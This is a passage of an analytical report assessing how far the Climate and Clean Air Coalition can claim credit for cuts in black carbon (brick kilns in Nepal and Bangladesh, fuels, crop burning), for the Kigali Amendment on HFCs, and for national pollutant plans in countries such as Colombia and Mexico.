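The EU is a strong rival explanation for Moldova's fuel limits. Moldova copied the limits from an EU directive and was revising its fuel and vehicle rules as part of its Association Agreement with the EU, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Moldova Charts Path To Cleaner Fuels, Vehicles*. It also had no refineries to protect and could buy clean fuel from its neighbours. Moldova would probably have adopted the limits eventually without the coalition, so the coalition can claim credit only for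 getting them adopted sooner. The ministry's timetable for meeting its EU obligations would help show how many years sooner.

### Rebuilding Nepal's brick kilns

The spring 2015 earthquake damaged about 350 of Nepal's 800 brick kilns. Owners had to rebuild them quickly, and none of the old ones followed an engineered design. In the usual type, the fixed-chimney kiln, hot air flows fairly directly through the stacked bricks. In a zigzag kiln, workers stack the bricks so that the air winds back and forth between them. The fuel then burns more completely, and more of the heat goes into the bricks.

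The coalition funded a project with ICIMOD, an intergovernmental mountain research centre in Kathmandu, to persuade owners to build zigzag kilns. ICIMOD and its partners drafted guidelines in June 2015, and ICIMOD (2015) reported the launch of a full building manual on 30 September. Nine owners rebuilt to the new designs, and others adopted the stacking and firing methods, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Building cleaner brick kilns in Nepal*. The owners paid the rebuilding costs of around $100,000 themselves and could expect to recover them within two years through lower fuel bills and better bricks.

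Britain's aid department then provided $2.9 million to convert 360 kilns. The coalition says that its manual led to this funding and that the conversions cut black carbon from Nepal's brick industry by 41% and carbon dioxide by 75%.

It is possible to check these two figures roughly against the measurements by Sangeet Nepal and colleagues. They found that zigzag kilns gave off about 0.01 grams of black carbon per kilogram of brick, compared with 0.03 for the older type, a cut of about two-thirds. The coalition says the 360 kilns were 60% of the country's total. If they made 60% of the bricks:

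*0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40, or a 40% cut*

That is very close to the claimed 41%. But the coalition's project page gives a total of 800 kilns, so 360 would be only 45% of them and the cut would be about 30%.

The carbon dioxide figure can't be right under the same assumptions. Even if the converted kilns had stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the industry's emissions would have fallen by only 60%. The measured difference in emissions between the two types of kiln was about 15% per kilogram of brick, which suggests a national cut of 9% or less.

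Other figures for the project also vary:

| Claim | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 85–90% less black carbon | ICIMOD's director, soon after the earthquake | The new technology |
| 60% less particulate matter | The coalition | Kilns in the project |
| 40–50% less coal | The coalition | Kilns in the project |
| 70 grams of coal per brick, down from 90–100 | The coalition | Kilns in the project |
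| Up to 30% less coal | ICIMOD's director, September 2015 | The whole industry's potential |

The director's claim about black carbon comes from Down To Earth's *The 2015 earthquake has given Nepal an opportunity*. A fall from 90–100 grams of coal per brick to 70 is a saving of 22 to 30%, so the coalition's two coal figures are inconsistent. The lower figure fits ICIMOD's estimate and is safer to use.

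The kiln measurements cover only four old kilns and three zigzag ones. Two of the three zigzag kilns burned only coal, while the older kilns burned briquettes or mixed rice husk with their coal, so the fuel may explain part of the difference. The study also wasn't fully independent. Co-author Bidya Banmali Pradhan coordinated the British-funded kiln programme at ICIMOD, according to The Himalayan Times' *Zigzag kilns hold promise for greening brick industry*.

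Even so, Nepal offers stronger evidence of the coalition's influence than Moldova. Guidelines were ready within months of the earthquake, when owners were deciding what to build. A kiln rebuilt to the old design might have stayed in use for many years. The coalition can't take credit for all 360, because Britain paid for most of the later conversions and some owners would have switched anyway to save coal. Letters or budget papers showing why Britain chose to fund the conversions would help settle how much credit the coalition deserves.

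The black carbon saving is small. The older kilns in the study each fired about 79 tonnes of brick a day. Saving 0.02 grams per kilogram of brick over a 180-day season comes to about 285 kilograms of black carbon per kiln, or roughly 100 tonnes a year for all 360 kilns. That is about a twentieth of Moldova's national total. The saving could be many times larger if the higher emission factors from other studies are more accurate. Even if the saving is small, the fall in smoke matters to people living near a kiln.

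Pakistan reported conversions on a much larger scale, with 8,000 of its 20,000 kilns switched to the zigzag method by 2021. The coalition says that it and ICIMOD trained kiln owners there. The Pakistani government and several international organisations also promoted cleaner kilns from 2019 to 2023, according to *Optimizing Fuel‐Based Environmental Strategies for Stack Emissions*, a study of kiln smoke. The number of kilns alone therefore does not show how much the coalition contributed.

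### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

A count of converted kilns can also overstate progress, because people may not operate them properly. In Bangladesh, four-fifths of registered kilns are already zigzag kilns, but most owners run them incorrectly and lose much of the benefit. *Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution from the Informal Sector* (Brooks, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could change that.

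Researchers assigned kilns at random to receive training or not and collected results from 276 of them during the 2022–2023 season. The training covered better brick stacking, steady feeding of fuel by one worker at a time, and ways to stop heat escaping. Some owners also received advice on motivating their workers, but this advice made no detectable difference. Teams of engineers spent about 30 hours at each kiln, weighing coal and counting bricks.

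About 65% of the kilns offered training adopted the two main practices, as did 20% of the kilns not offered it. The first group had 120 adopters, but at the second group's rate about 36 of them would have changed anyway, which leaves 84 attributable to the training. The true effect was probably somewhat larger, because owners in the second group had copied the practices by sending staff to learn from kilns in the programme.

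The journal version, *Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution from Informal Brick Kilns* (2025), found that offering the training cut energy use by 10.5% on average and fine particle emissions by an estimated 0.45 tonnes per kiln per year. The researchers valued the benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions alone at 65 times the cost.

The trial is much better evidence of energy savings than of soot reductions. The researchers calculated fine particle emissions from energy use with a standard emission factor and did not report black carbon as an outcome. Their direct readings of combustion gases were too erratic to show a clear improvement on average.

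The coalition did not fund the trial, which was paid for by Stanford Impact Labs, the research network J-PAL and the Good Ventures Foundation. Its links to the trial are indirect. Brooks and colleagues cite a 2019 plan for Bangladesh's brick industry that the coalition supported, and one of those colleagues, Sameer Maithel, works for Greentech Knowledge Solutions, an Indian company that wrote the Nepali kiln manual with the coalition and ICIMOD. The coalition may have helped to develop and spread expertise that the trial used, but the trial's results can't be counted among its own achievements.

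The coalition's support for modern kilns in Bangladesh seems to have been less promising than training. It helped a state-backed lender finance cleaner technology, but modern kilns cost five to ten times as much to build and run as traditional ones and still make up less than 2% of the country's kilns. Training cost about $30,500 for the whole trial, or $166 per kiln. The measurements would have cost more, but the coalition could afford a similar trial in one of its larger kiln or stove programmes.

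### Stoves and open burning

Home heating and cooking accounted for an average of about 44% of black carbon in the countries that Redeyoff and Schindlbacher studied. The coalition's work on household energy has mainly been assessments, in places such as Togo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and help finding money. The coalition says a study it funded in Mongolia led to an $18 million loan programme for energy-efficient homes there.

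A new stove does little to cut emissions if the family keeps cooking on the old one as well, so counting the stoves handed out doesn't measure the benefit. In 2021 the coalition was paying for a tool that would let countries measure the results of clean cooking programmes consistently. This was sensible, but nine years after the coalition's launch it was too late to provide baselines for its early stove projects.

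The coalition's work on open burning has focused on crop waste. Farmers burn straw because it clears a field cheaply before the next planting. In Punjab, the coalition worked with an agricultural training institute to show villages how to manage straw without burning it. It reported that burning fell by 95% in the pilot villages and that it detected no field fires there in autumn 2019. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But villages that agree to a pilot may be unusually willing to change, and a project team can give a few villages attention that a whole state won't get.

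Fires are visible from space, so this is one of the easiest of the coalition's claims to test. A researcher could compare fires in the pilot villages with those in neighbouring villages before, during and after the project. The coalition has already funded a map of fires across sub-Saharan Africa, so it has access to the necessary skills.

The coalition gives less attention to rubbish burning in its list of results. Its projects in cities such as Accra have promoted waste separation, which can reduce burning if the city then collects the sorted waste. Collection records would help show whether burning fell, but someone would also have to check how much rubbish residents still burned.

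### Are black carbon emissions falling?

The coalition's co-chairs wrote in the 2020–2021 report that black carbon emissions were "going down". They credited better kilns, fuels, vehicles and household energy, along with a worldwide push for clean air. They also called the coalition "instrumental" in changing the trends for some pollutants. They did not say how much emissions had fallen, or what would have happened without the coalition.

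China is probably the most important part of the explanation. Asianet Newsable's *Scientists Push Black Carbon Cuts as Fastest Route to Cleaner Air* reports that average black carbon concentrations in Beijing fell by more than 80% between 2012 and 2025, which researchers at COP31 credited to a series of national clean-air programmes. Beijing was a government priority, so it may have improved more than the rest of the country. Concentrations also depend on the weather and can't be converted directly into tonnes emitted. But China is so large that even a much smaller national fall would outweigh anything the coalition achieved with kilns in Nepal.

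The coalition can claim little credit for that. It has given China scientific support, but its joint report on combining climate and air policy appeared only in September 2019, years after the clean-air programmes began. That report presented Chinese policies as examples of good practice, so the coalition may have learned more from China than the other way around.

Canada has reported a 40% fall in black carbon emissions between 2013 and 2024 (Down To Earth, 2026), or about 4.5% a year. The coalition's grants didn't pay for this, because they go to poorer countries. Cleaner diesel engines replacing older ones probably account for part of the fall. Comparing the fall from each source with the dates of Canada's own rules would show how much those rules don't explain and international cooperation might.

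In 2017 the members of the Arctic Council set a voluntary target of cutting their combined black carbon emissions to between 25% and 33% below the 2013 level by 2025. Canada had cut its own emissions by more than 33% by 2024, but that doesn't show whether the group as a whole met the target. The coalition lists the agreement among its milestones, although the Arctic Council was working on soot before the coalition existed.

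European governments have been more cautious. In May 2024, officials preparing a revision of the Gothenburg Protocol had still not settled how to cut black carbon further, according to Redeyoff and Schindlbacher.

### The peer network and its funding

At COP30 in 2025, nine countries announced that they would coordinate their policies on black carbon. Their Peer Network on Sectoral Action on Black Carbon grew to 12 members on 16 November 2026, when Cambodia, Mexico and Panama joined, Down To Earth reported. The coalition, the Clean Air Fund (a philanthropic organisation) and other partners support the network, whose members share technical knowledge and campaign together.

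Several members had set targets before the network existed. Chile has promised to cut black carbon by 25% from its 2016 level by 2030, Colombia by 40% from its 2014 level, and Mexico by 51%. The network didn't produce these targets, but it could help members meet them. Vehicles produce 85% of Panama's black carbon, according to its environment minister, and officials there could learn from countries that have already tightened their diesel rules.

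A lack of money is a bigger obstacle than a lack of contacts. The Clean Air Fund counted $824 million of development finance in 2023 for projects that tackled major sources of black carbon, less than 0.5% of all development finance. The coalition's 2025 budget for all its pollutants was about 3% of that $824 million, so it has more to gain from influencing how development banks and governments spend their money than from spending its own. It says it influenced British spending in Nepal this way.

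The coalition's next black carbon project is a $600,000 national strategy on soot and air quality in Uzbekistan, due to start in December 2026, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan, CCAC discuss methane and black carbon emissions reduction* (2026). Before then, the government and the coalition have time to measure the main sources and publish what Uzbekistan already plans to do about them.

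## What did the coalition deliver on HFCs?

In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades. This agreement, the Kigali Amendment, is the biggest result the coalition associates itself with. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition (2025) claims an "instrumental role" in delivering it, but the record supports a smaller one. The coalition gave some developing countries data they lacked and kept ministers interested, but the proposal to cut HFCs was older than the coalition, and several of the countries that most needed persuading weren't members.

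### How the Kigali Amendment works

The amendment limits how much HFC a country produces and consumes, not how much it emits. Louise du Toit sets out the treaty's definition in the volume by Yamineva and colleagues:

*Consumption = production + imports − exports*

Customs officers can check cylinders of gas at a port far more easily than anyone can check leaks from millions of refrigerators. Each HFC counts toward a country's limit according to its warming effect. The treaty's values for this effect range from 53 to 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of the strongest HFC uses up as much of the limit as 279 tonnes of the weakest. A country can therefore comply partly by switching to weaker HFCs.

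The limits depend on which group a country belongs to:

| Group | HFC baseline years | First limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019, 40% in 2024 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024, 10% cut in 2029 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia, including India | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028, 10% cut in 2032 | 85% cut in 2047 |

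Five countries in eastern Europe and central Asia have slightly easier terms than other developed countries. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the tenth anniversary, explains that the ten hot countries got more time because some alternatives to HFCs work less well at high temperatures.

Baselines also include an allowance for HCFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that HFCs were replacing. For most developed countries, the allowance is 15%. For example, a hypothetical country that used HFCs equivalent to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and HCFCs equivalent to 40 million, would have a baseline of 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 106 million tonnes. From 2036, it could use up to 15% of that, or about 16 million tonnes.

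The treaty bans trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments a strong reason to join. The equivalent ban for HFCs takes effect only in 2033. Until then, parties only have to discourage exports of HFC technology to countries outside the agreement.

Rich countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty. The two groups have equal numbers of members on the committee that runs the fund, and the treaty links developing countries' obligations to whether they receive the money and technology. The coalition's Accelerator is modelled on the treaty but is not backed by binding limits.

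### Seven years of negotiation

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009, three years before the coalition began. The main steps from there to adoption were:

| Date | In the negotiations | What the coalition did |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Micronesia and Mauritius make their proposal | It didn't exist |
| 2010 | Canada, Mexico and the United States make one too | It didn't exist |
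| August 2012 | Opponents still block formal talks | Paid for HFC inventories in six developing countries |
| June 2013 | Presidents Obama and Xi agree to work together on a phase-down through the treaty | No known part |
| September 2013 | Opponents still block formal talks | Ministers in Oslo backed a phase-down under the treaty |
| November 2015 | Parties meeting in Dubai open formal talks and aim for an amendment in 2016 | Partners such as Canada had supported this beforehand |
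| December 2015 | Formal talks are due to resume in 2016 | Ministers in Paris backed an amendment in 2016 |
| June 2016 | India and the United States promise to work for an amendment that year | No known part |
| July 2016 | Negotiators meet in Vienna | Ministers in Vienna pressed for an ambitious deal |
| October 2016 | Parties adopt the amendment after an all-night session | Partners were among the donors who had pledged money |

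Three of the coalition's six founding governments, Canada, Mexico and the United States, had committed to an amendment on HFCs before they founded the coalition, so their later support for the amendment can't be credited to the coalition.

Their opponents included China, India and Brazil. They argued that HFCs belonged under the climate convention because these gases don't harm the ozone layer. They also said the Multilateral Fund was already short of money for phasing out HCFCs. None of the three countries belonged to the coalition in 2016, so it couldn't press them directly as members.

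### Did the inventories and statements matter?

The inventories are the coalition's most distinctive contribution. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition approved the first six in August 2012, for countries that used medium or large amounts of HFCs, and added more money in March 2013. The treaty didn't yet cover HFCs, so it gave governments no reason to count them. From an inventory, a ministry could learn which industries used the gases, how fast demand was likely to grow and where companies could avoid the most potent ones. Negotiators could use those figures to work out what a proposed limit would cost, and had good reason to stall without them.

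Without the coalition, this work would probably have come later. After 2016 the Multilateral Fund spent $18.7 million helping 141 countries prepare for the new rules, including by setting up reporting systems. The coalition started four years earlier, when the data could still influence the talks.

Researchers could still find out whether the inventories affected the six countries' positions in the negotiations. They could use IISD's detailed summaries of the negotiations, which include many countries' positions, to compare what the six said before and after their inventories with what similar countries said over the same years.

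The coalition also organised conferences on alternatives to HFCs and ran demonstration projects, according to UNEP (2016). The projects could have reassured governments that feared cleaner equipment would fail in hot weather. But that fear evidently remained, since the final deal gave ten hot countries several more years to comply.

The case that the ministers' statements had influence is weaker, because they mostly followed moves made elsewhere. The Oslo communiqué came three months after Obama and Xi reached their understanding, and the Paris one came a month after the parties in Dubai had set the same goal. When ministers met in Vienna in July 2016, negotiators were already working on an amendment's terms. A public promise can make it harder for a minister to back out, but most of the governments making these promises already wanted an amendment.

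Shortly before countries adopted the HFC deal, donor countries and philanthropies pledged $80 million to help carry it out. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition notes that all the donor countries were its partners. This is weak evidence of its influence, since rich governments that wanted an HFC deal were also likely to join a coalition that campaigned for one.

### What else produced the amendment?

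The June 2013 understanding between Obama and Xi probably did more to bring about an HFC amendment than anything the coalition did, because it shifted the position of China, a leading opponent. India shifted later. In June 2016 it negotiated a joint statement directly with the United States that linked an amendment to more money for the Multilateral Fund, which addressed one of the opponents' main objections.

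European rules had also weakened the case for delay. The EU had regulated HFCs since 2006 and tightened its rules in 2014, so manufacturers already had a market for alternatives. In 2013 it also stopped accepting carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. Factories in developing countries could earn the credits under the Kyoto Protocol, and the credits were worth so much that they encouraged factories to make more HFC-23 just to destroy it. China and India were major producers of HCFC-22, so the loss of European buyers may have made it less attractive for them to keep HFCs under the climate treaties.

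Chemical companies had commercial reasons to want a global deal. Du Toit recounts how American producers of the older ozone-destroying chemicals came to support international limits once they faced strict rules at home. They wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules, and they expected to profit from selling substitutes. By 2016 substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, and companies that sold them stood to gain similarly from a worldwide phase-down.

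The treaty's own institutions may have mattered most. Its secretariat had worked behind the scenes on HFCs since 2009. The Multilateral Fund had paid for earlier phase-outs, so developing countries had some reason to trust promises of support. Delegates also appealed to the treaty's record and to the pride of what they called the "ozone family". Du Toit says no single factor explains the deal. She doesn't mention the coalition in her account of the negotiations, though a separate chapter of the volume covers it.

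The parties would therefore probably have adopted an amendment without the coalition, perhaps in the same year. The inventories, trials and contacts may still have brought the deal about slightly sooner or made its limits slightly stricter.

Even a small contribution from the coalition could have avoided a lot of emissions. Suppose it brought the amendment and all its limits forward by a year. Without the coalition, the world would have spent one more year at about the 2020 level of HFC emissions, which UNEP puts at the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and one year fewer by 2050 at the lower level that follows the cuts. If that lower level is 1 billion tonnes (an invented figure), the coalition would have saved 0.45 billion tonnes. Even a 1% chance that it made that difference would mean an expected saving of 4.5 million tonnes, over six times the combined methane cuts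 that the oil and gas partnership reported for its first three years. But nobody knows whether the real chance was 1%, 20% or close to zero.

### Is the amendment working?

The amendment's main benefit is preventing growth in HFC emissions. UNEP projects that annual emissions would otherwise have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, to 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It expects the amendment to avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century. The 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that guides the treaty estimated the avoided warming at 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Du Toit had cited an earlier estimate of 0.2 to 0.4°C.

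These projections compare the amendment with a world without HFC controls, but some governments had acted before it and others have since gone beyond it. By 2024 the EU had cut its HFC consumption by 72% from its baseline, while the amendment required a cut of 40%. National and European rules therefore account for some of the avoided warming.

By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. They include the largest users, such as China, India and the United States. The 22 that had not ratified include Iran, Iraq and Algeria. They also include Kazakhstan, one of the first seven countries in the coalition's Accelerator, and Uzbekistan, which is due to join the programme. Ratification in either of these two countries would be an unusually clear test of what the programme can add.

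Reported production and consumption of HFCs peaked worldwide in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries they peaked in 2022, which UNEP calls a significant achievement because it came well before their limits took effect. But companies may have stocked up and then bought less, since 2022 was the last baseline year for most of these countries and importing more up to then raised their later limits. Stockpiles run out, so figures for the next few years should show whether stockpiling explains the decline.

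Lower consumption also takes a long time to reduce emissions, because HFCs remain inside refrigerators and air conditioners. Researchers cited by du Toit found that emissions continue for about 20 years after production stops. The 2022 assessment found that HFCs and related chemicals were still entering the air in larger amounts than expected. The next assessment was due at the end of 2026.

Measurements have exposed an especially large problem with HFC-23, the by-product that factories are supposed to destroy as far as practicable. Its concentration in the air rose by 35% between 2011 and 2019. Between 2015 and 2017, measured emissions exceeded reported ones by 24,400 tonnes. Each tonne warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, so:

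*24,400 × 12,690 = about 310 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent*

That is about four times the 78 million tonnes that the Multilateral Fund's investments are helping to avoid, by UNEP's count. Factories may have destroyed less than governments reported, or some may have gone unreported. Emissions have since fallen but remain well above the reported figures, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. IISD described the gap between measured and reported emissions as one of the more contentious issues at the parties' 2025 meeting.

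The treaty's fund is also short of money. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported during the negotiations. Even under a binding treaty, the parties agreed on only $695 million, 41% to 57% of the estimate, and nearly half of the $695 million was left over from earlier years.

### Recovering old refrigerant

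Since the amendment limits new HFCs but not the gas already inside machines, the coalition has moved towards recovering that gas, most of which would otherwise eventually leak. Technicians can clean the recovered gas for reuse or send it for destruction.

Japan and the coalition launched an initiative on managing refrigerants throughout their lifecycle in 2021 and published a resource book in early 2022, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Lifecycle refrigerant management*. In December 2022 the Multilateral Fund began paying countries to measure their stocks of old refrigerant and plan what to do with them. It has since supported 127 countries with $12 million.

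The coalition's work came first, but recovery was not a new idea. The ozone treaty's parties had discussed it since the early 1990s, and campaigners published their own influential report in 2022. Drafts of the fund's decision would show whether it drew on the coalition's material. If it did, a small initiative helped direct money to far more countries than it could have funded alone.

Destroying HFCs is harder than counting them, and UNEP reports that earlier pilot projects struggled because transport was expensive and they couldn't collect enough refrigerant to keep running. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition is now testing destruction in cement kilns in Kenya, Malawi, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Using kilns that are already running avoids the cost of building a special plant, but someone still has to collect the gas from repair shops and scrapyards. Operators can reliably measure how much refrigerant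 they destroy by weighing it, but to calculate the emissions avoided, they would also have to check that it would otherwise have leaked.

### Dumped air conditioners

When one country tightens its rules on refrigerants or efficiency, manufacturers can sell the banned models in countries with weaker rules. These models are cheap to buy, but their owners pay high electricity bills for years, and the country ends up with more equipment that needs HFCs. A 2020 study by two NGOs, CLASP and the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, found widespread dumping of inefficient air conditioners in ten African markets, as KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports.

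The coalition held a workshop on dumping in 2023 and has since paid for a study of how to stop it in Latin America and the Caribbean. African governments went further in 2025, when their negotiators announced the Dakar Declaration on Shared Responsibility on behalf of 54 countries. The negotiators called for better access to efficient equipment as well as an end to dumping, since a ban alone could leave poorer families without cooling.

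The *Kigali +10 Declaration to Advance Global Atmospheric Protection*, written for the amendment's tenth anniversary, calls for "shared responsibility between exporting and importing countries". The matching phrase suggests that the African negotiators influenced the text. The coalition's contribution is harder to identify. It helped keep attention on the problem, but CLASP and its partner had documented it three years before the coalition's workshop.

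Neither declaration stops shipments, so import records would be a better test of the coalition's advice. Customs officers can note the refrigerant and efficiency rating of each model. If poor models lose market share faster in countries where the coalition has worked than in similar countries nearby, its advice may have helped.

### Rwanda's project and the other funders

Rwanda helped lead the push for the amendment. A coalition project there works with the national environment authority, Rwanda Polytechnic and Centro Studi Galileo, an Italian training company. It teaches staff to estimate and monitor HFC emissions and promotes efficient equipment, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. The project's description gives no measured cut in emissions.

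Repair records could provide a rough leak rate. Technicians top up machines that have leaked, so the rate is roughly the gas they add each year divided by the gas the machines hold. If a group of shops has equipment holding 2,000 kilograms of refrigerant and technicians add 300 kilograms in a year, the leak rate is about 15%. An evaluator could compare the rate before and after training, and with the rate at shops whose technicians are still waiting for training.

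Many organisations now work on cooling, including in Rwanda, where an African centre for sustainable cooling and cold storage offers training and research alongside the coalition's project. A philanthropic programme called K-CEP gave $50 million for cooling work in 57 countries in its first four years, according to SEforALL's *Chilling Prospects 2022* (2022). That is about as much as the coalition committed to projects on all its pollutants between 2022 and 2025.

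More private money may follow. In September 2026, with the coalition's support, governments relaunched the Friends of the Kigali Amendment, a group that campaigns for faster action. At the same meeting, climate philanthropies set a goal of raising $100 million for HFC cuts and sustainable cooling, according to KT Press' *Ten Years After Kigali Amendment, the Race to Deliver on Sustainable Cooling* (2026). If the coalition wants credit for helping to raise this money, it should ask the donors now how much they would have given without its involvement.

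## Did the national plans it paid for change what governments did?

By early 2022 the coalition had helped 37 countries plan cuts in short-lived climate pollutants, according to its *A Decade of National Planning and Institutional Strengthening* (2022). Shine gives the aim of this support as rapid, large-scale national action, which a finished plan does not achieve by itself. The planning work changed what some governments measured and promised, but there is much less evidence that it changed their budgets or laws.

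### How a government makes a plan

Chris Malley and other researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) have delivered much of this support. His colleague Aghaji (2025), in *Understanding national action plans to reduce Short-Lived Climate Pollutants*, describes most of these steps:

1. **Team.** The government sets up a small group, usually in the environment ministry. In the Maldives the coalition paid to establish a whole air quality division.
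2. **Inventory.** Officials estimate how much of each pollutant comes from each source, in enough detail to separate, say, old diesel engines from new ones.
3. **Scenarios.** They project emissions without new policies, mainly from population and economic growth, and then with a set of extra measures.
4. **Ranking.** Ministries compare the measures and choose priorities.
5. **Endorsement.** A minister or the cabinet approves the plan.
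6. **Pledge.** The government puts some of the measures into its national climate pledge under the Paris Agreement.

Officials build the inventory and scenarios with SEI's LEAP-IBC software. LEAP calculates emissions, and IBC (the Integrated Benefits Calculator) estimates the early deaths and crop losses the measures would avoid.

In an invented example, a million households each burn 2 tonnes of wood a year, and each kilogram gives off 1 gram of black carbon, for a total of 2,000 tonnes a year. If the number of these households grows by 2% a year, emissions will reach about 2,440 tonnes in ten years. If the plan moves half of the households to gas, which produces almost no black carbon, emissions will be about 1,220 tonnes instead. The government can announce a 50% cut because emissions will be half the projected level, but they will be only 39% lower than today.

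The gap between the two scenarios is an estimate of what the country could achieve, not of the coalition's effect, because the government might have adopted some of the measures without a plan.

The estimates of avoided deaths can help an environment ministry persuade other ministries, which it can seldom order to act. For example, it can show the health ministry how many lives cleaner stoves would save. Daniel Benefor of Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency said it was important to agree on the data at the outset because "someone needs to own the results".

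### What the projects produced

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition has funded 196 projects since 2022 and had completed 28 of them by the end of 2025. It has published results for those 28 and a forecast for all 196.

| Result | Completed projects | Expected from all projects by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| National plans for these pollutants | 14 | Not given |
| National methane roadmaps | 23 | Not given |
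| National climate pledges supported | 21 | Not given |
| Plans or strategies for one sector | 13 | 153 |
| New or stronger policies, laws and regulations | 4 | 37 |
| Better systems for tracking emissions | 3 | 46 |
| Plans for raising money | Not given | 33 |

A methane roadmap is like a national plan but covers only one pollutant. The same country can appear in several rows, so the 14 plans, 23 roadmaps and 21 pledges add up to 58 results but come from only 35 countries. Mexico and Pakistan are on all three lists. Some of the 14 plans also follow earlier ones. Mexico had already published a strategy in 2019, and Togo had adopted a plan in 2020. A second plan may be better than the first, but counting it as a new result makes it harder to see whether anyone carried out the first.

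In the summary of its 2025 report, the coalition wrote that countries had adopted the 153 strategies or were already carrying them out. Later in the report, it gave 153 as the number it expected countries to endorse and implement by 2028. The completed plans, roadmaps and sector plans total only 50, so 153 is more safely read as a forecast.

The forecast of 37 laws and regulations is ambitious but not absurd. Completed projects produced one law or regulation for every seven projects. To reach 37, the remaining 168 projects would have to produce 33, or about one for every five. The newer projects focus more on regulation. The forecast for tracking systems requires a larger increase, from one for every nine projects to one for every four.

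The Climate and Clean Air Coalition (2017) counted 11 national laws, regulations and standards in a single year, but credited them to its work on bricks, diesel and waste, not to national planning. For 2019–2020, it reported four newly endorsed national plans, and three laws and regulations in Kenya, Rwanda and Vietnam. The yearly counts may use different definitions, so they can't be reliably added together. The earlier count suggests that work with a single industry can lead to regulation without a national plan.

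### How much of the national pledges is the coalition's doing?

By the end of 2025, 83% of the countries in the Paris Agreement had pledged measures for sectors that emit methane, such as farming and waste. The coalition reports that this is more than 70% higher than in the pledges made before 2020.

The coalition helped some of these countries directly. Aghaji puts the number it has helped to update their pledges at 34. The agreement had 195 parties, so 83% is about 162. Suppose, generously, that none of the 34 would have included methane measures without the coalition:

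*(162 − 34) ÷ 195 = 66%*

About two-thirds of countries would still have had such measures. The coalition may also have influenced other countries through its written guidance and regional workshops. But governments had other reasons to include methane. Most had joined the Global Methane Pledge, and the Paris Agreement required all of them to submit new pledges in 2025.

A measure in a methane-emitting sector is also a weak commitment. Of the 119 countries that had joined the Global Methane Pledge by October 2022, 96 covered methane in an overall greenhouse gas target, but only 15 had a target for methane itself (Sánchez-Triana, Shindell and colleagues, *Integrating Air Quality Management and Climate Change Mitigation*, 2023). A country with only an overall target can meet it by cutting carbon dioxide.

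The coalition found that 92% of countries had measures for sources of particles rich in black carbon (soot), but only 5% mentioned the benefit of reducing black carbon. A country that buys electric buses to cut carbon dioxide emissions counts towards the 92% even if nobody in its government has thought about black carbon, so the figure is almost no evidence of the coalition's influence.

The 5%, or about ten countries, is more revealing because the planning method is meant to link climate and clean air in this way. Ten is a small number after more than a decade of work. But if the coalition had helped most of those countries, that would be good evidence of its influence, since chance alone would account for fewer than two (10 × 34 ÷ 195 = 1.7). Even a strong overlap wouldn't prove that the coalition caused the change, because countries that already cared about air quality may have been more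 likely to ask for help. The coalition could start by publishing the names of the ten countries so that readers can check the overlap.

The strongest testimony comes from Colombia, whose pledge includes a 40% cut in black carbon. John Henry Melo Pineda, who coordinated the pledge's update, said that without the coalition "we wouldn't be talking about black carbon goals". He was in a position to know, but he made the comment for an article marking the coalition's tenth anniversary.

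Another Colombian official, Francisco Charry, said half of the 40% cut would come from measures the country was taking against greenhouse gases and half from additional measures aimed at the main sources of soot. If Colombia would have taken the greenhouse gas measures anyway, the coalition can claim to have influenced a cut of at most about 20%, and only once Colombia carries out the additional measures.

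### Mexico's plans stalled

Mexico helped to set up the coalition's planning programme and in 2013 published one of the programme's first national planning documents. An official at INECC, the government's climate research institute, later said that the recommended actions had not been carried out.

The official spoke to researchers from the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam for *Learning by Doing* (2021), which compares planning in Mexico and Nigeria. The researchers held seven interviews with people from the two governments, research institutions and the coalition's secretariat. They all have reason to speak well of the work, so an admission of failure from them is more credible than praise.

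INECC tried again, reusing data from the 2013 document in LEAP-IBC, and in 2019 the government published a strategy with nine measures in eight sectors. The strategy was not legally binding. INECC could do research and advise, but only the environment ministry could turn the measures into policy, and the strategy seemed to have little support there. INECC also consulted fewer people than its Nigerian counterpart, and the Potsdam researchers concluded that wider consultation would have won more backing.

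According to an INECC researcher, the model's results seemed to convince policymakers, and the ministry began to use parts of the model when it updated Mexico's climate pledge. The model improved the analysis, but INECC still lacked the authority to act on it.

Mexico's firmer commitments came at least partly from elsewhere. Mexico issued its 2018 rule on methane from oil and gas before the second strategy, and after a joint promise with Canada and the United States. It also pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut black carbon by 51%. The 2013 document may have contributed to that target, since it drew attention to the same pollutants. Drafts of the pledge would show whether officials used the document's figures.

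### Nigeria got its plan approved, then struggled to apply it

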